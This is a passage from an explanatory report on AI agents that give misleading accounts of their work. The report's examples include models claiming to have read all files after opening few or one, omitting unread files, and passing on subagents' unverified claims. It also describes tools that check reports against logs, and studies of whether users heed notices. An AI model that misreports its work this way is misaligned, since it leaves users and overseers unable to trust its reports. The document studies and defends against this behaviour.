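| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they denied the gap or didn't mention it, both of which Smyth and colleagues call misleading. That rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

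Some of the false claims were extreme. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one file but reported reading all 240 in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample", but it never opened 46 of them. One of those 46 contained the only planted defect it missed.

Failing to mention unread files is harder to judge than a false claim, because an agent can reasonably search a large folder instead of reading all of it. In another release check, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the model its contents. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in 54 it didn't mention the gap, which a test that counted only false statements would have missed.

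Agents missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often in runs where they falsely claimed a full review as in runs where they touched every file. The false claim did not cause the misses; agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. They missed even more in runs where they admitted a gap, partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, whose defects were hard to spot. But in those runs, readers knew that files remained to be checked.

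Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to finish their work. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when it could not complete a task, but the three later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

The rates come from only five tasks, which the researchers developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, so the results may be biased for or against that model. They also chose large collections because smaller ones did not reliably produce false claims. The 67.9% rate therefore describes only agents' long, tedious reviews. When the grading model judged each incomplete run eight times, all eight labels agreed for 91.1% of runs. Most disagreements were over whether a report had claimed completeness or only failed to mention the gap.

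### Handing the reading to subagents

A main agent can divide a large review among *subagents*, which each read some of the files and report back. Smyth and colleagues did another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half and prohibiting them in the other half.

Subagents made the reviews more thorough. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%.

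That increase overstates the problem, because incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 and misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. But the number of runs that admitted a gap also fell, from 66 to 12. This may be because the main agent sees only what its subagents report. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

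### Reports from ordinary work

False reports are also common outside tests designed to produce them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

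In the related cases that Yang and colleagues studied closely, the agent had usually done real work and then overstated what it achieved. One agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for its host program. It reported that the plug-in should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. The researchers suggest reporting instead that the test with the stand-in had passed and that startup in the real program still had to be checked.

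*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that pursue a patient's case through many steps. In its tests, agents clearly claimed completion in 717 final summaries, but 233 of these (32%) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome.

Reports have to leave things out, though. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and few people would read it. A short report should therefore focus on gaps that could change the reader's decision.

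### Designs that do not rely on the agent

The status line that reduced fabrication after tool failures still depends on the model to write the correct status. Four designs instead have software build a report from records the agent doesn't control.

| Design | What it takes in | What it shows, and to whom | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage statement | Logs of searches and file reads, and a list of indexed folders | Shows the user what the agent searched and read | The log has gaps, or nobody listed the missing folder |
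| Links from claims to records | The full record of a session | Shows a reviewer the file or tool result behind each claim | A link is wrong, or it leads to a genuine but outdated source |
| List of sources not obtained | Failed downloads, empty searches and open questions | Shows the user what the agent looked for and did not get | The agent never looked for the missing document |
| Operator alert | The agent's report, its log and an outside list of documents | Shows the operator false claims and missing folders | The alert is false, comes too late or goes unread |

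A coverage statement needs a strict definition of reading. In OverclaimBench, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines, so "all files opened" could mislead. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) uses a model to judge how agents use stored information, and it counts text as read by that model only if the reading tool returned the text and it remains in the model's context. Search excerpts, omitted text and failed reads do not count. A statement based on this rule could distinguish files read in full from files read in part.

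The log must also be complete and record the text that reached the model, since the code around an agent may shorten a file after a tool has fetched it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a firm checking whether its document agent had approval for every attachment it emailed to outsiders in March. The mail gateway's log is good evidence only if it is complete for the whole month. Similarly, a statement that an agent opened no other files can be trusted only if the log of file reads is complete.

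Even a complete log can't show that a model understood what it read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in corrected form, certified the proof and claimed to have checked every line. "Read" in a coverage statement can therefore mean no more than that the text reached the model.

Commercial research agents display some of their activity, but not enough to show what they did not read. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) describes these displays as simplified and incomplete. One user of OpenAI's Deep Research could see that it was searching or reading a page, but complained that "the information displayed is very limited".

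### Tracing a claim to its source

A reviewer who doubts a particular claim needs the record behind it, which may be buried in hundreds of tool calls. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that organizes the record of an agent's session in three layers:

1. *Trace records* preserve each message, tool call and result, with links to the original transcript. Ordinary software extracts these by fixed rules and flags any missing or unfamiliar entries.
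2. *Evidence nodes* group related records, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
3. *Workflow nodes* group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting data, checking a result or stating a conclusion.

Labeled links connect the nodes. One link might show that a script produced a table, and another that the table supports a claim. On a dashboard, a reviewer can follow the links from the final claim back to the original records.

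In one of the two case studies, an agent added a function to a software library, and the first version of the function passed a test. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing inputs, added a safeguard and ran another test. The final report mentioned one passing run, but LEDGER showed which test checked which behavior.

Kim, Miao and Liu did not test whether LEDGER helps reviewers find more errors or work faster. A model builds LEDGER's top two layers. The researchers warn that its groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible.

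LEDGER would expose a claim to have read a file that the agent never opened. It would not expose the missing amendment, because "60 days" would link to a real clause containing that figure. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes also tying each claim to the version of its source and to a manifest identifying the corpus used. An investigator could later establish that the contract assistant had answered from a collection without the amendments folder, though this would not have warned the employee.

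### Sources the agent looked for and did not get

A list of failed searches can give that warning if the agent looked for the right thing. *Omni-Decision* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about video and other media while keeping a checklist of the evidence it needs. One entry, the date of a scene in Fiji, is marked "unfilled" until the agent finds a title card showing the date. The agent uses the checklist to choose its next action, but a developer could also print any unfilled entries below the answer.

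In the version of the contract case where a letter mentions the amendment, the list would say that the amendment was not found. In the original version, the list would be empty because the assistant never looked for an amendment. A company could fix this by requiring the assistant to search for amendments whenever someone asks about a contract. The list would then show which folders the assistant searched and that the search found no amendment.

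The list must also separate failed lookups from negative findings. The MateriApps program recorded "no README" after a server error, which would have put a confident, false entry in the list.

### Alerts to the operator

Some faults are better reported to whoever runs the system. If the amendments folder is missing from the index, any employee who asks about a contract may get a wrong answer, but only an administrator can add the folder. Software could compare the index with the legal department's register each night and send an alert when a listed document is missing.

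Other alerts could check the agent's claims. In *StructAgent* (2026), a separate auditor checks an agent's claim that it has finished. In one task, the agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences and announced that it was done after 8. The auditor checked the spreadsheet, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 cities were there. This works because the task fixes the number of cells in advance, whereas a question about a contract doesn't specify how many documents are relevant.

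Yang and colleagues built a more general checker, FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a report with the log of the work. They tested it on 2,356 claims, 484 of which were unfaithful by their labels. The detector caught 421 of these and raised 42 false alarms. The same underlying model, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, caught 289 and raised 78 false alarms. The researchers warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors, and that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

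FaithDetector can catch "I read every contract" when the log shows otherwise, but like LEDGER it would miss the amendment.

### The contract answer with a coverage statement

The left column below shows the answer the employee received. The right column shows what the employee could have seen instead.

| Answer alone | Answer with a coverage statement |
|---|---|
| The company must give 60 days' written notice (supply agreement, termination clause). | The supply agreement requires 60 days' written notice (termination clause). |
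| | Searched: the signed-contracts folder. |
| | Read: one passage of the supply agreement. |
| | Not searched: the contract-amendments folder, which is missing from the index. |
| | An amendment could change this answer. Ask the legal department before sending notice. |

The assistant writes the first line, which now describes what the agreement requires instead of what the company must do. Software uses the log to fill in the lines about searching and reading. For the next line, the software also needs a list of the folders on the company's drive to compare with the index. The last line is a fixed sentence that appears when a folder of contract documents is missing.

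Without the list of folders, the software could only write, "This search covered no other folder." That sentence would also be true at a company with no amendments, but it could still help an employee who remembered signing one. If the amendments existed only in a lawyer's email, the folder list would not show them either.

The notice would also appear on every contract question until someone fixed the index, and employees might soon stop reading it. Alerting the operator is therefore the better remedy for this fault, and the notice protects employees in the meantime. If the operator has an estimate of how much such searches miss, the notice could include it.

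### Whether people read notices and check more

People rarely check the sources cited in AI answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, led to a click on a cited source. In a study of chat assistants, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every platform, yet remained satisfied with the answers. So few readers would see a coverage statement placed behind a link.

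Source links can also reassure people without informing them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 4,927 US adults saw AI answers to questions about policy and other public issues. Reference links raised trust about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that showing sources raised trust in answers to factual and technical questions, and that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answer. A coverage statement looks much like a list of sources, so a reader who only glances at it might trust the answer more.

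Displays of uncertainty have the opposite problem. When Li and Aral highlighted passages the AI was unsure about, people trusted the answer less and were less willing to share it. The effect was smaller but still present when a second color marked the passages the AI was confident about. But the highlighting didn't lead people to check more, as they clicked less and spent less time on the answer than people who saw it without highlighting.

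Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tracked more closely how people check AI answers. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. Some saw no uncertainty information, while others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

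None of the three displays made people significantly more accurate. Participants who saw uncertainty for each step searched the web less and opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw none. Those who saw it for each word agreed with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That would be reasonable if the figures were reliable, but they note that such figures are often overconfident.

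General warnings seem weak too. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested notices on 52 people, including a warning that information "may be inaccurate or incomplete". The notices' placement made no significant difference, and some participants took the notice as a sign of honesty. But the measure was poor, since people rated the notice's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no notice, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold. In a larger study, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a warning about AI before editing an AI version of their paragraph and again before choosing which version they preferred. They still endorsed the AI's text.

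The most encouraging result comes from a study of news articles. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) tested 40 people's responses to articles with no notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Both notices made readers check sources more. The detailed one had the larger effect, but it also lowered trust, which the one-line notice did not. This suggests that a short notice can prompt checking without lowering trust, although the study was small and its notices described how the article was written, not what was missing from it.

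In the experiments with one-sided legal arguments, asking students about the missing side reduced their bias, but a general reminder did not. By the same reasoning, a specific notice such as "the amendments folder was not searched" should help more than a general one such as "this answer may be incomplete".

How much people care about a gap also depends on the task. *CRiDiT* (2026) studied how trust changes during conversations with a chatbot. Participants accepted incomplete answers to open-ended questions but were stricter about tasks that demanded precision. One wanted a complete risk analysis but said, "I do not have the energy to read everything." A question about a notice period needs a precise answer, so employees might pay attention to a gap there that they would ignore in a market summary.

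None of these experiments tested a notice that named a missing document, so it is still unknown whether such notices work. Yang and colleagues also say that the effect of their proposed reports on readers' decisions has not yet been tested.

Researchers could test the two versions of the contract answer by giving some employees the answer alone and others the answer with a coverage statement that accurately described the index. The index would be missing the amendments folder in half the cases. The statement would be useful if it led employees to call the legal department more often when the folder was missing, but not when the index was complete. If calls rose equally in both cases, the statement would have made employees warier without helping them tell which answers to check.
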